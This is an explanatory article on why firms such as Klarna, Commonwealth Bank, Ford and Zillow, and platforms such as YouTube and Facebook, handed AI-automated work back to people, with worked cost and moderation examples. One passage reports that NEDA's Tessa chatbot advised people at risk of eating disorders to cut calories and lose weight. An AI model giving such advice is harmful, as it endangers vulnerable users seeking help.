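# Why companies roll back AI automation and hand work back to humans

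## What does it mean to hand automated work back to people?

A rollback is a company's decision to return to people some or all of the work it had given, or had announced it would give, to an AI system. These systems include chatbots that answer customers, filters that remove posts, and models that rank job applicants or forecast house prices. Rollbacks also take different forms. A bank may cancel 45 redundancies before the staff have left, a carmaker may hire engineers to work beside tools it keeps, and a payments firm may keep its chatbot running while promising that any customer who wants to deal with a person can do so.

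These reversals come as employers increasingly name AI as a reason for cutting jobs. US employers announced 692,510 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. That total was 41% lower than a year earlier. But cuts for which employers named AI rose by 160%, to 142,393, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the same data.

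An AI-attributed layoff is a job cut that the employer says was due to AI, whether or not an AI system took over the work. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) attributed most of the recent workforce reductions to broader economic conditions rather than automation alone. In its October 2025 survey of 321 customer service leaders, only 20% had cut agents because of AI. If no AI system took over the work or was going to, hiring again later is ordinary recruitment.

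The press uses the nickname "AI boomerang" for rehiring workers, often the same people, after a layoff attributed to AI, as Bussewitz (2026) reports for the Associated Press in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*. SHL, a firm that sells employment tests, calls it "AI rebounding", according to Hong (2026) in *‘AI rebounding’*. These terms don't match rollbacks exactly, because they exclude cuts that a company cancels before making them and include employers who hired again because business picked up. Hong reports that among US hiring managers who told the staffing firm Robert Half they had reinstated roles cut because of AI, 39% cited increased business demand.

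### Automation, augmentation and escalation

Under full automation, an AI system does a task from start to finish without a person acting on each case. Under augmentation, people keep the task and use AI to do it. Both definitions apply to tasks, and a job consists of many tasks. Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, blame much of the confusion in public debate on commentators who infer the future of a whole profession from what a system can do at one task. In their example, a front-line call-centre agent resets passwords, verifies one-time codes and looks up orders. A company could fully automate these tasks and still need someone for calls that raise several problems at once or switch between languages. It could also hand one of the tasks back to its existing staff without rehiring anyone.

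Escalation means passing a case from the AI system to a person. Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, told Bussewitz that customer service chatbots often need to do this, so escalation alone isn't a sign that a company has changed its mind. A rollback begins when the company deliberately sends more kinds of cases to people.

Companies that automate customer service often track the containment rate, the share of customer contacts that end without reaching a person, whether or not the problem was solved. The resolution rate is the share of contacts in which the problem was solved. A caller who hangs up in frustration raises the containment rate but not the resolution rate, so a manager who looks only at containment can conclude that a failing system is saving money.

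In parallel running, a company keeps people on the work while an AI system does it too, and compares the results before deciding whether to cut staff. If the company drops the system at that point, it has ended a trial rather than handed work back, because people never stopped doing the work.

### Rollback and repair

Rolling back automation differs from repairing it in who does the work afterwards. Suppose a social platform's filter wrongly flags and removes too many harmless posts (false positives). The platform could repair the system by retraining the filter, in which case software still decides what stays up. It rolls the work back if it lets human reviewers decide what happens to flagged posts instead.

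Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, similarly distinguish repair, which improves a system that stays in use, from abandonment, which ends that kind of automation. They tie abandonment to actual or potential harm. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, define it more broadly as any decision to stop building or using an AI system, before or after launch, and treat it as neither good nor bad in itself. Their definition suits companies better, since a firm may well drop a harmless system because it costs too much. But abandonment counts as a rollback only if people take over the work, not if the work stops.

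Ravindran and colleagues use the term "quality-driven reversion" for when a company rolls back or redesigns automation once quality, customer experience or reliability falls too low. The term is useful for some cases, but it covers both rollback and repair, and it builds a cause into the definition. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which cancelled 45 job cuts in 2025, told the trade publication Information Age that its assessment of the roles had been wrong. This admission was about staffing and doesn't show how well the bank's voice bot worked.

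A company can repair its AI and hand part of the work back to people at the same time. Ford, for example, reprogrammed its AI quality tools and hired veteran engineers to look for faults.

Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that people lose skill and confidence while a system decides for them, and that switching it off does not restore the human capacity it displaced. Staff who have left also took with them unwritten knowledge of how the work is done. Frimpong relies more on earlier automation research than on measured cases of systems being withdrawn, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. The argument is still a good reason to examine what happened to the people separately from what happened to the system.

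### Two scales

A company that hands automated work back to people may withdraw the AI altogether, restrict it to easy cases, or keep it running with a person available. It may cancel planned job cuts before they take effect, rehire the staff it let go, hire others under new titles or as contractors, or hire nobody. Any of these choices about the AI can be combined with almost any of the choices about staffing.

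Forecasters expect much of the return to human workers to be inconspicuous. Gartner (2025) predicted that half of the organisations planning large cuts to their customer service workforce would abandon those plans by 2027. It later predicted that half of the companies that attributed cuts to AI would rehire for similar functions by 2027, "but under different job titles". Forrester, another advisory firm, expects employers to reverse half of all AI-attributed layoffs quietly, with the work going to workers offshore or coming back at significantly lower wages, according to The Next Web's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced, and paying them less* (2026).

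Four well-known cases differ widely on these scales, by the companies' own accounts. Klarna, a Swedish payments firm, explained its position to Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, and in an interview with Bloomberg. Commonwealth Bank gave its statement to Information Age. The US property company Zillow (2021) set out its decision in a results announcement, and Ford described its hiring to reporters, including Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*.

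| Company | What it did with the system | What it did about the people |
|---|---|---|
| Klarna, 2025 | Kept the chatbot, with a person available on request | Took on freelance agents, two at first, and still did not replace employees who left |
| Commonwealth Bank, 2025 | Announced no change to its voice bot when it reversed the cuts | Cancelled 45 job cuts |
| Zillow, 2021 | Wound down a home-buying business that depended on price forecasts | Cut about 25% of its workforce and hired nobody to carry on the buying |
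| Ford, 2023–2026 | Kept its AI tools and reprogrammed some | Hired 350 veteran engineers, some of them former employees |

"The company replaced its staff with AI and regretted it" describes none of the four well. Klarna was still using a few thousand outsourced human agents in May 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, so it had never fully automated its customer service. IBTimes UK's *Klarna Slashed 40% of its Staff for AI* nevertheless describes it as "scrambling to rehire humans". Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, hoped that the new freelancers would eventually replace the outsourced agents, so a good part of the plan was to swap one group of people for another.

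Commonwealth Bank's staff had not yet left, and the union said they could stay in their roles, move within the bank or still take redundancy. Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) quotes a statement in which the bank presented the voice bot as a way of "automating simple queries", so the bot may have handled only easy cases from the start.

Many readers learned of Ford's story through headlines such as The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026). "Rehire" fits only some of the engineers, because others came from suppliers. In a Bloomberg report carried by SupplyChainBrain as *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*, Ford's chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, spoke of "relying more and more on automated quality systems". He was describing a gradual shift towards automation, which is quite different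 from a layoff in which AI took 350 jobs. Zillow's case is, strictly speaking, an abandonment rather than a rollback, because the company stopped buying homes and no human buyers took over from the forecasts.

### What outsiders can see

Companies publicize automation more than they publicize its reversal. Challenger publishes a monthly count of announced job cuts and has tracked AI as a stated reason since 2023. There is no similar established count of reversals, and Bussewitz writes that it is hard to know how often they happen. Lucy Beaumont of SHL suggested to Bussewitz that companies keep quiet partly because shareholders may have liked the original cuts, and executives would have to admit that the company was not ready for them.

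When a reversal becomes public, somebody usually had a reason to publicise it. The Finance Sector Union disclosed Commonwealth Bank's reversal, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. Zillow had losses to explain to its investors. Ford's executives talked about their veteran engineers in the same week that the research firm J.D. Power ranked Ford first among mainstream brands for initial quality, so they had a success to report. Siemiatkowski presented Klarna's change of course as a promise to customers.

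The public cases therefore probably over-represent household names, firms with active unions or public shareholders, and failures strange enough to make the news. A mid-sized insurer that lets a chatbot contract lapse and adds six people to its phone team leaves almost no public record. Deployments that run smoothly for years also give reporters little to write about. Because both failures and successes are under-reported, counting the known failures can't produce a failure rate.

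Academic collections of cases have the same weakness. Johnson and colleagues chose their 40 algorithms partly by how much public documentation existed, and they suspect that some organisations had reasons for abandonment that never appeared in public sources, such as shareholder pressure. Chappidi and Singh add that decisions made before launch are even harder to observe. Frimpong notes that Amazon dropped an experimental recruiting tool and never published a post-mortem explaining why it failed, so outsiders do not know how the tool affected the habits of the recruiters who had consulted it.

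### How much weight each kind of source can bear

A company's own statement is the best evidence of what it decided and whether its system is still running, but much weaker evidence of how well the system performed. Commonwealth Bank said its voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union said calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime to cope, as Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports. Neither side was neutral. A company's statement is more credible when it goes against the company's own interest, as the bank's later admission of "error" did.

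Companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors in filings and other formal disclosures, so figures from these sources are more reliable than figures from an interview. Zillow's write-down of about $304 million on its stock of homes is one such figure. The explanation that accompanies such a figure is still management's own. Courts and official inquiries can test one side's account against the other's, but few corporate rollbacks receive that kind of scrutiny. Frimpong contrasts Amazon's tool, for which the public record is mostly journalism, with a fraud-detection algorithm at the Dutch tax authority, where a parliamentary inquiry established that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families.

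Press reports supply dates and direct quotations, but a dozen articles about Klarna's regrets may rest on a single source. Ivanova, PYMNTS and Bussewitz, for example, all draw on the same Bloomberg interview with Siemiatkowski. Reports can also introduce errors when they repeat a story. Hong dates Ford's hiring of the engineers to June 2026, but Ford hired them over three years and disclosed the hiring that month.

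Surveys can reach firms that never make the news, so they are the main check on a sample of famous cases, but they rely on what respondents say. In SHL's survey, 19.1% of American respondents said that AI had replaced them and that their employer had later asked them to return. These workers may not know whether an AI system really took over their jobs, and some may not have gone back. Most of the firms behind these numbers also have a commercial interest, since SHL sells tests, Robert Half places workers, and Gartner and Forrester sell advice. Gartner's figures for 2027 are forecasts, not yet supported by any count of actual rehiring.

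## Why did Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and others bring people back to customer service?

Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, said he was recruiting people again because focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of the company's customer service. Commonwealth Bank cancelled its 45 job cuts after misjudging how many calls its staff would still have to answer. Both companies kept their AI, and by late 2025 Klarna was crediting its chatbot with more work than before it resumed recruiting.

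### Klarna's claims in 2024

In February 2024, Klarna launched a customer service chatbot built with OpenAI and published its first results. *Klarna froze hiring because of AI* (Hogg, 2024) reports that the bot was handling two-thirds of customer service chats, which Klarna equated with the work of 700 full-time agents. The average conversation had shrunk from 11 minutes to two, and repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. Klarna expected the bot to improve its profit by $40 million that year.

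In an interview for CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, Siemiatkowski explained that the $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for outside customer service suppliers that year and what it now expected to pay. This was a forecast, made when the assistant had only just launched, but it held up well. A year later, in the filing for its stock market listing, Klarna put the assistant's 2024 savings at $39 million, according to The Information, which still considered them "pitifully small" for a company that had talked so loudly about AI.

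The other figures are harder to interpret because none of them is a resolution rate. A two-minute average, for example, may reflect quick answers or quick handovers to a person. Ivanova quotes Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the bot in 2024, as saying that it recited the company's documents, quickly passed him to a human and acted "basically as a filter". He also praised it for not making things up.

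The fall in repeat inquiries is better evidence that the bot was solving problems, because customers with unsolved problems often come back. But some give up, which would also reduce repeat inquiries. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that customers were as satisfied with the bot as with human agents, and that Klarna's main test was whether the bot made fewer and less severe mistakes than people do.

He also said that Klarna had needed about 3,000 agents on average before the launch. The 700 were about 23% of that total, although the bot was taking two-thirds of the chats. Part of the gap may come from work that agents did outside chat, but a gap would also appear if the bot took mostly the short, simple conversations and left the long ones to people.

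### Who lost work at Klarna

Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna's customer service agents all worked for large outside providers, and that Klarna now needed a little more than 2,000 of them. Klarna therefore had no customer service staff of its own to fire, contrary to the popular story that it fired 700 and later had to rehire them. Information Age, for instance, wrote that the company "rehired some of its human customer service staff after replacing them".

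The loss of work therefore fell on the suppliers' employees. Some may have lost their jobs and others may have moved to different clients, but Klarna's figures don't show how many did either. Investors expected the suppliers to suffer. Shares in Teleperformance, a large call-centre company, fell steeply after Klarna's announcement, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), a reprint of the Bloomberg interview with Siemiatkowski.

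Klarna's own workforce also shrank for other reasons. In 2022 it laid off around 800 people after investors turned against loss-making technology firms. Siemiatkowski said none of the people laid off worked in customer service and complained that people had wrongly linked the layoffs to the chatbot. Klarna stopped recruiting in October 2023 and let its headcount fall as employees left. It had 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022, 4,352 a year later and 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to Banking Dive, which took the numbers from the listing documents.

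The company's explanation for this decline changed. In February 2024 a spokesperson told Hogg that AI did not directly explain the fall in headcount during 2023, though it was beginning to influence recruitment. In the 2025 filing, Klarna attributed the reduction to a strategic decision to cut headcount and gain efficiency "by leveraging AI in our business". Both statements can be true, since a company can decide to shrink first and find the tools afterwards. But by 2025 Klarna was selling shares, and investors would find a smaller payroll more appealing if it resulted from AI rather than a shortage of money.

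Klarna's costs followed a similar course. In the newsletter Fintech Takes, Alex Johnson points out that the company's spending on customer service and operations fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023, before the chatbot existed, and then to $203 million in 2024. Because the drop was larger in the year before the launch than in the year after it, Johnson concludes that generative AI may have contributed less than Klarna suggested.

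That is fair for the two years together. For 2024 alone, the fall of $37 million is close to the $39 million that Klarna credited to the assistant, and costs might otherwise have risen because the company was processing more purchases. The assistant probably saved roughly what Klarna said it did, but it wasn't responsible for most of the cost-cutting that people came to associate with it.

### The change of course in 2025

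In May 2025, a month after Klarna paused its plans for a US listing, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that "cost unfortunately seems to have been a too predominant evaluation factor when organising this", and that the result was "lower quality".

"This" could also refer to outsourcing, though most reports took it to mean the chatbot. During its lean years Klarna had both outsourced more of its operations and turned to AI to get cheaper service. Siemiatkowski's remedy was to invest in "the quality of the human support" and eventually to replace the outsourced agents with people Klarna recruited itself, which would be an odd response if only the chatbot had disappointed him.

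Siemiatkowski had already told CBS News in 2024 that people should still have the option of reaching a human. In 2025 he promised more prominently that customers always could, and he changed his plan for who would answer them.

Klarna began with two agents, who could log in from anywhere in Sweden and choose their own hours, with pay starting at 400 kronor (about $41). Siemiatkowski called it "an Uber type of setup" and hoped to attract students, people in rural areas and some of Klarna's more enthusiastic customers. In the same interview, he predicted that the company's workforce would fall from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year as people left, and that better technology might speed up the decline.

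Later that month he clarified his remarks, and the trade journalist March (2025) presented the result as a refinement of the AI strategy in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. Klarna's results for the first quarter of 2025 support this view. Finextra reports that customer service cost per transaction had fallen by 40% in two years while, according to Klarna, customers remained as satisfied as before.

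Steady satisfaction is hard to reconcile with "lower quality". The average may hide the worst cases, because fast answers to many simple questions can outweigh the poor ratings of a minority with a disputed payment or a stolen account, who need a capable person and can't find one. Or Siemiatkowski may have been comparing the service with what he wanted Klarna to become, rather than with its own past. He gave no measurement of the decline, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

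In September 2025, just before the listing, he said in Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) that Klarna had "over indexed" on using AI to cut costs and had spent six months correcting this. He gave an example unrelated to chatbots. Klarna had saved about $2 million by replacing Salesforce's software with its own tools, which was too little to matter to investors who wanted growth and better products. Klarna had more than two dozen vacancies at the time. At least part of the return to hiring therefore looks like a shift from cutting back to expanding, which Klarna might have made even if the chatbot had been faultless.

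### What Klarna's AI has done since

The workload of Klarna's chatbot kept growing. On an earnings call in November 2025, Siemiatkowski said that it was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved the company $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told the publication that Klarna had "overpivoted" on AI, but she was criticizing its earlier strategy, and Klarna was still investing in the chatbot.

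It is hard to judge from agent-equivalents whether automation is advancing, because they don't show the bot's share of the work. Siemiatkowski's starting figure of 700 agents at the beginning of 2025 makes the increase about 22%, but the listing documents had already put the figure above 800 for 2024, which would make the increase smaller. The number of people using Klarna grew by 28% during 2025 (Klarna, 2026). If customers got in touch about as often as before, the bot's share of the work may have stayed level or fallen slightly, and human agents would have had more to do at the end of the year than at the beginning.

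Klarna reported for the fourth quarter of 2025 that its headcount had fallen by 49% since the end of 2022 while revenue had grown by 104%, and that annual revenue per employee had reached $1.24 million. The fall in headcount is almost no help in judging how much of its customer service agents' work AI has taken over, because those agents were not on Klarna's payroll in the first place.

Klarna is still handing new kinds of work to AI. On 17 November 2026 it gave a small group of users an assistant that helps with shopping, bookings and returns, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant*, and it wants the assistant to handle other everyday requests later. Klarna's rollback was therefore slight. It recruited some people and publicly committed to human contact, but it has published no figures showing that conversations moved from the chatbot back to agents.

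### Commonwealth Bank's miscounted calls

Commonwealth Bank's case depended on whether its staff were getting more calls or fewer. In July 2025 the bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, American Banker reports. It attributed 45 of the cuts to a new voice bot on its customer inquiry line and said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

Union members who answered the phones disagreed. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* called the claim "an outright lie" and said managers were telling team leaders to answer calls to cope with rising demand. The union also said the bank kept refusing to be open about call volumes. It took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

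Both sides' numbers could have been right. Suppose that without the bot, staff would have received 5,000 more calls a week than before, and the bot handled 2,000 of them. The bank could truthfully say the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, even though staff were answering 3,000 more than before. The number of staff the bank needs depends on the second figure. According to the union, management admitted it had not properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for several months. If so, the bank's mistake was a poor forecast of demand, and the bot may have worked much as intended.

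Even if accurate, the bank's figure gave weak support for cutting 45 jobs. Divided among 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is about 44 calls each, or fewer than nine a day. Even at 20 minutes a call, that is around 15 hours of work per person per week. Unless the roles were part-time or the calls unusually long, the bot had not removed enough work to fill 45 jobs. The bank may have had other reasons to think it needed fewer people, but it did not make them public.

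The bank backed down in August, days before the next hearing. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and so the roles were not redundant. The admission mattered because under Australian law a redundancy is genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job. The bank apologised to the 45 employees and said it was reviewing its internal processes. The union said some of them had worked there for decades and had spent weeks worrying about how to pay their bills.

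The error would probably not have come to light so quickly without the union. The people who knew that the phones were busy were the ones whose jobs were at stake, and their union could demand the call data before a tribunal.

The reversal was also small compared with the bank's plans for AI, and the 45 roles were less than 2% of its roughly 2,400 contact-centre staff. In the same month, the bank announced a partnership with OpenAI and credited an AI-powered messaging app with cutting call-centre waiting times by 40%. The bank also has an AI agent that connects retail customers to the right kind of support, and it has since decided to extend the agent beyond its retail business, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*.

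Commonwealth Bank has continued to cut jobs in other areas. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports a round of redundancies among its technology workers that the union called "savage". The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reports that the heads of Australia's four biggest banks, including Commonwealth, faced two days of questions in parliament in November 2026 about thousands of jobs lost to AI and offshoring. Job losses from AI are hard to separate from those caused by offshoring. Information Age notes that news emerged in 2025 that Commonwealth Bank was hiring more than 100 software engineers in India, months after dismissing hundreds of workers in Australia.

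### How a chatbot can raise costs

A company can automate half of its customer contacts and end up paying more than before. The calculation below shows how, using invented but plausible prices.

A hypothetical company receives 100,000 customer contacts a year and pays $6 for a person to handle each one, or $600,000 in total. It then adds an AI system that takes every contact first, at $1 each. Contacts that still reach a person now cost $9 each, because the system has handled the easy ones. Some customers whom the system seemed to have helped come back with the same problem and go to a person.

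| | People only | AI seems to resolve 70%, a tenth of those return | AI seems to resolve 50%, a fifth of those return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the AI system | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Contacts passed straight to a person | 100,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Customers who return and reach a person | 0 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost of people | $600,000 | $333,000 | $540,000 |
| Total | $600,000 | $433,000 | $640,000 |

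The first system saves 28%, while the second loses $40,000 even though half of all contacts appear to end without a person. A manager who looked only at the containment rate and still assumed that a human contact cost $6 would calculate the second system's total as $400,000 and report a saving of $200,000.

The company loses money because the easy contacts were already cheap to handle. If the hard half cost $9 each and the average was $6, the easy half must have cost $3 each. Automating 50,000 easy contacts therefore saves $150,000, or $50,000 after paying $100,000 for the AI system. The 10,000 customers who come back cost $90,000, leaving the company $40,000 worse off.

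The total cost depends on the true resolution rate, the share of customers who never need a person. This is 63% for the first system and 40% for the second. At a resolution rate of *r*, each contact costs 1 + 9(1 − *r*) dollars on average. The company breaks even when that equals $6, which happens at a resolution rate of about 44%. Each percentage point above or below that rate saves or costs the company $9,000 a year.

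Real companies would also need to include the cost of building and supervising the system, and of losing customers who leave without complaining. They can't reduce their staff in exact proportion to the number of contacts, especially if demand is rising, as it was at Commonwealth Bank. These factors raise the break-even point. Falling AI prices lower it only slightly. Even if the system were free, it would still have to resolve a third of this company's contacts to break even.

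### Drive-throughs and a helpline

Fast-food restaurants had a similar problem. McDonald's tested automated order-taking with IBM at more than 100 American drive-throughs and ended the test in the summer of 2024, after about three years. Customers' videos had made the system's errors famous. Ivanova mentions bacon on an ice cream and an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets. The videos don't show how often the system made such errors.

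McDonald's chief executive, Chris Kempczinski, said in 2021 that an early voice-ordering trial at ten Chicago restaurants was getting about 85% of orders right and that staff had to step in on about a fifth. At a drive-through, an employee has to stay within earshot to do this, and a wrong order holds up every car behind it, so the savings from the other four-fifths can easily disappear. When McDonald's ended its test with IBM, it said it still expected voice ordering to be part of its future.

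By August 2025, Taco Bell had installed voice AI at more than 500 drive-throughs, and customers were posting videos of its mistakes and of their own pranks, including an order for 18,000 cups of water. Dane Mathews, the chain's chief digital and technology officer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was reconsidering where to use the technology, and that people might do better at busy restaurants with long queues. Taco Bell was looking to have AI take orders at some places and times and staff take them at others, and it did not announce a withdrawal.

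The stakes were much higher at the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. In spring 2023, shortly after the staff of its telephone and chat helpline voted to unionise, NEDA told them it would close the service. It cited the growing number of callers in crisis and the legal liability this created. People looking for help could still use Tessa, a chatbot on body image and preventing eating disorders, although NEDA's chief executive said a chatbot could not replace human interaction.

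At the end of May, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, published the replies she had received from the chatbot Tessa. It had recommended losing one to two pounds a week and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa offline within a day.

Tessa's academic designers wrote the original chatbot's replies in advance and tested it in a randomised trial with about 700 women, in which it reduced their concerns about weight and shape. Cass, the company that ran the software, later added generative AI, which allowed the chatbot to produce answers that no clinician had written. The trial's results did not apply to that version. NEDA withdrew Tessa but did not reopen the helpline, so it abandoned the chatbot without handing the work back to humans, and people who had relied on the helpline had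 neither service from NEDA.

### Evidence from companies that kept their AI

The best-known field study of AI in customer support, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), examined AI that helped human agents rather than replacing them. It followed 5,172 support agents at a large software company that introduced an AI assistant to different groups at different times. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. The staggered introduction allowed the researchers to compare agents who had the assistant with those who did not yet have it.

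Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained most, and those with two months' experience did about as well as unassisted colleagues with more than six months'. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work declined a little. The study measured problems resolved rather than chats that never reached a human agent, which makes it more informative than most of what companies publish. But the assistant dates from 2020 and 2021, and today's models are far more capable, so the results are a poor guide to what AI can now do by itself.

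They do suggest caution about the order in which companies proceed. The assistant had learned from the conversations of the firm's best agents. A company that lets such people go loses a source of good examples for its next system, as well as the people most able to handle the cases that system can't solve. Klarna had also started with augmentation. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that its agents used an AI co-pilot before the chatbot began answering customers directly.

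The evidence on full automation comes mostly from companies' own statements, some of which describe success. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in 2025 that it had cut its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000 because AI agents were handling around half of its customer conversations, with satisfaction scores similar to those of human staff. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of the affected employees to other jobs within the company. But Salesforce also sells these AI agents, under the name Agentforce, and The Information had reported earlier that year that Salesforce was struggling to find buyers for them, so Benioff had a strong incentive to present his own company as proof that they worked.

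Klarna's chatbot took two-thirds of the chats and replaced less than a quarter of the agents. If his numbers are right, Salesforce's AI took half of the conversations, and the company cut 44% of its support staff. In that case, either the AI was handling problems that took nearly as much work as the average one, which would be impressive for technical support, or Salesforce cut more staff than the AI alone could justify. The first explanation would be more likely if staff numbers stayed down without a rise in repeat contacts or in work sent to contractors.

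## What happened when platforms relied on automated content moderation?

Since 2025 the largest social platforms have been moving content moderation from people to software, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, plans to go much further. The best-documented return to human moderation came in 2020, when YouTube and Facebook brought back reviewers they had sent home at the start of the pandemic. Neither company had sent them home to save money, but both published figures on what changed while the reviewers were away, which few companies in other industries have done.

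A customer can call again if a chatbot fails to help, but a moderation error takes down harmless content or leaves dangerous content up. With any given software, a platform can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

### How software and reviewers share the work

A classifier is a program that scores each post for how likely it is to break a particular rule. A platform typically lets the classifier remove the highest-scoring posts, sends doubtful ones to human reviewers and leaves the rest alone. Reviewers also look at posts that users report. Users whose posts are removed can appeal, traditionally to a person.

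YouTube explained in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that its reviewers' decisions also help train the software. It added that every quarter, reviewers clear millions of videos that the software has flagged.

Even a good classifier will produce millions of false alarms when very few posts break the rules. In an invented example, 5,000 of 1,000,000 posts (0.5%) break the rules. The classifier catches 90% of these (4,500) and wrongly flags 1% of the other 995,000 (9,950). If the platform removes everything flagged, it takes down 14,450 posts, and only 31% of those removals are correct. Meta calls this percentage "precision" and estimates it by having people label samples of removed content, according to *Precision* (2025).

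Suppose the platform has reviewers who judge 95% of posts correctly, whether or not the posts break the rules. If they check all 14,450 flagged posts, they remove 4,275 bad posts and mistakenly remove about 498 harmless ones, so nearly 90% of removals are correct. However, the platform has to pay for 14,450 reviews, and 225 bad posts that the classifier found stay up.

The platform could also let the software act without human review only on the posts it scores highest. Suppose 3,000 of the bad posts and 150 of the harmless ones score high enough.

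| Arrangement | Bad posts removed | Harmless posts removed | Correct removals | Posts people review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software removes everything it flags | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% | 0 |
| People check everything it flags | 4,275 | 498 | 90% | 14,450 |
| Software removes the surest cases and people check the rest | 4,425 | 640 | 87% | 11,300 |
| Software removes the surest cases and nobody checks the rest | 3,000 | 150 | 95% | 0 |

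A platform that suddenly loses its reviewers has to choose between the top and bottom rows. It can remove everything the software flags, including 9,950 harmless posts, or it can remove only the surest cases and leave up 2,000 of the 5,000 bad ones.

### YouTube without its reviewers

In March 2020, YouTube chose to let its software remove more videos, knowing that some would be innocent, rather than limit enforcement to what its remaining reviewers could handle. For violent extremism and child safety, it accepted even lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled. The removed videos included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

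YouTube removed 11.4 million videos in the second quarter of 2020, up from 6.1 million in the first, according to Tubefilter (2020). That is an increase of 87%, although YouTube described it as more than double. According to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, about four times as many as in the previous quarter. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%.

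That doesn't mean half of the removals were wrong. Uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of them, and someone whose video was harmless has more reason to appeal than a spammer does. Reinstatements rose from roughly 0.7% to 1.4% of all removals. Even 1.4% is a minimum, because many people with a good case never appeal. They also had less reason to appeal because YouTube had mostly stopped issuing strikes, the penalties that can eventually cost a user their channel, for removals that no person had reviewed.

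The change in the success rate of appeals is more informative than the rate in either quarter. Uploaders appealed about the same share of removals in both quarters, but their success rate doubled. The software was therefore almost certainly making mistakes at a higher rate than software and reviewers had together.

In September, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing more reviewers back. He said that machines could not be as precise as people, and that YouTube had deliberately erred on the side of removal. YouTube said it was assigning the returning reviewers where they would have the greatest effect.

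### What Facebook stopped finding

Facebook also sent its reviewers home in March 2020, but its enforcement figures rose in some categories and fell in others. The company acted on 22.5 million pieces of hate speech in the second quarter, up from 9.6 million in the first, according to *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020). Guy Rosen, who ran the company's integrity work, attributed the increase to better detection in English and wider use of automation in languages such as Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian. The company also acted on 8.7 million pieces of terrorist content, up from 6.3 million.

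Over the same period, the number of suicide and self-injury posts that Facebook acted on fell from 1.7 million to 911,000, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020). Instagram also acted on less of this material, and on less child nudity and sexual exploitation. Rosen said Facebook relied heavily on people in these areas to judge posts and to improve the software that finds identical or near-identical copies. When reviewers are absent, the platform may therefore miss both the posts they would have identified and copies of those posts.

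The absence of reviewers can't explain the whole decline. Facebook had acted on 5 million suicide and self-injury posts in the last quarter of 2019, and the steepest fall came in the first quarter of 2020, when reviewers were at work until March. The number of removals also doesn't measure how much harmful material users saw. Facebook normally estimates this by sampling what people view, but during the disruption it couldn't do this for violent content or adult nudity.

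The numbers recovered in the third quarter. Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* shows that Instagram acted on 1.3 million pieces of suicide and self-injury content, up from 277,400, and on about twice as much child nudity and sexual exploitation. By August, Facebook had brought many reviewers back online from home and a smaller number into offices. It still had fewer reviewers than usual in the third quarter, but it reserved the most sensitive material for them, and its software had improved. The returning reviewers and the better software probably both contributed to the recovery, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

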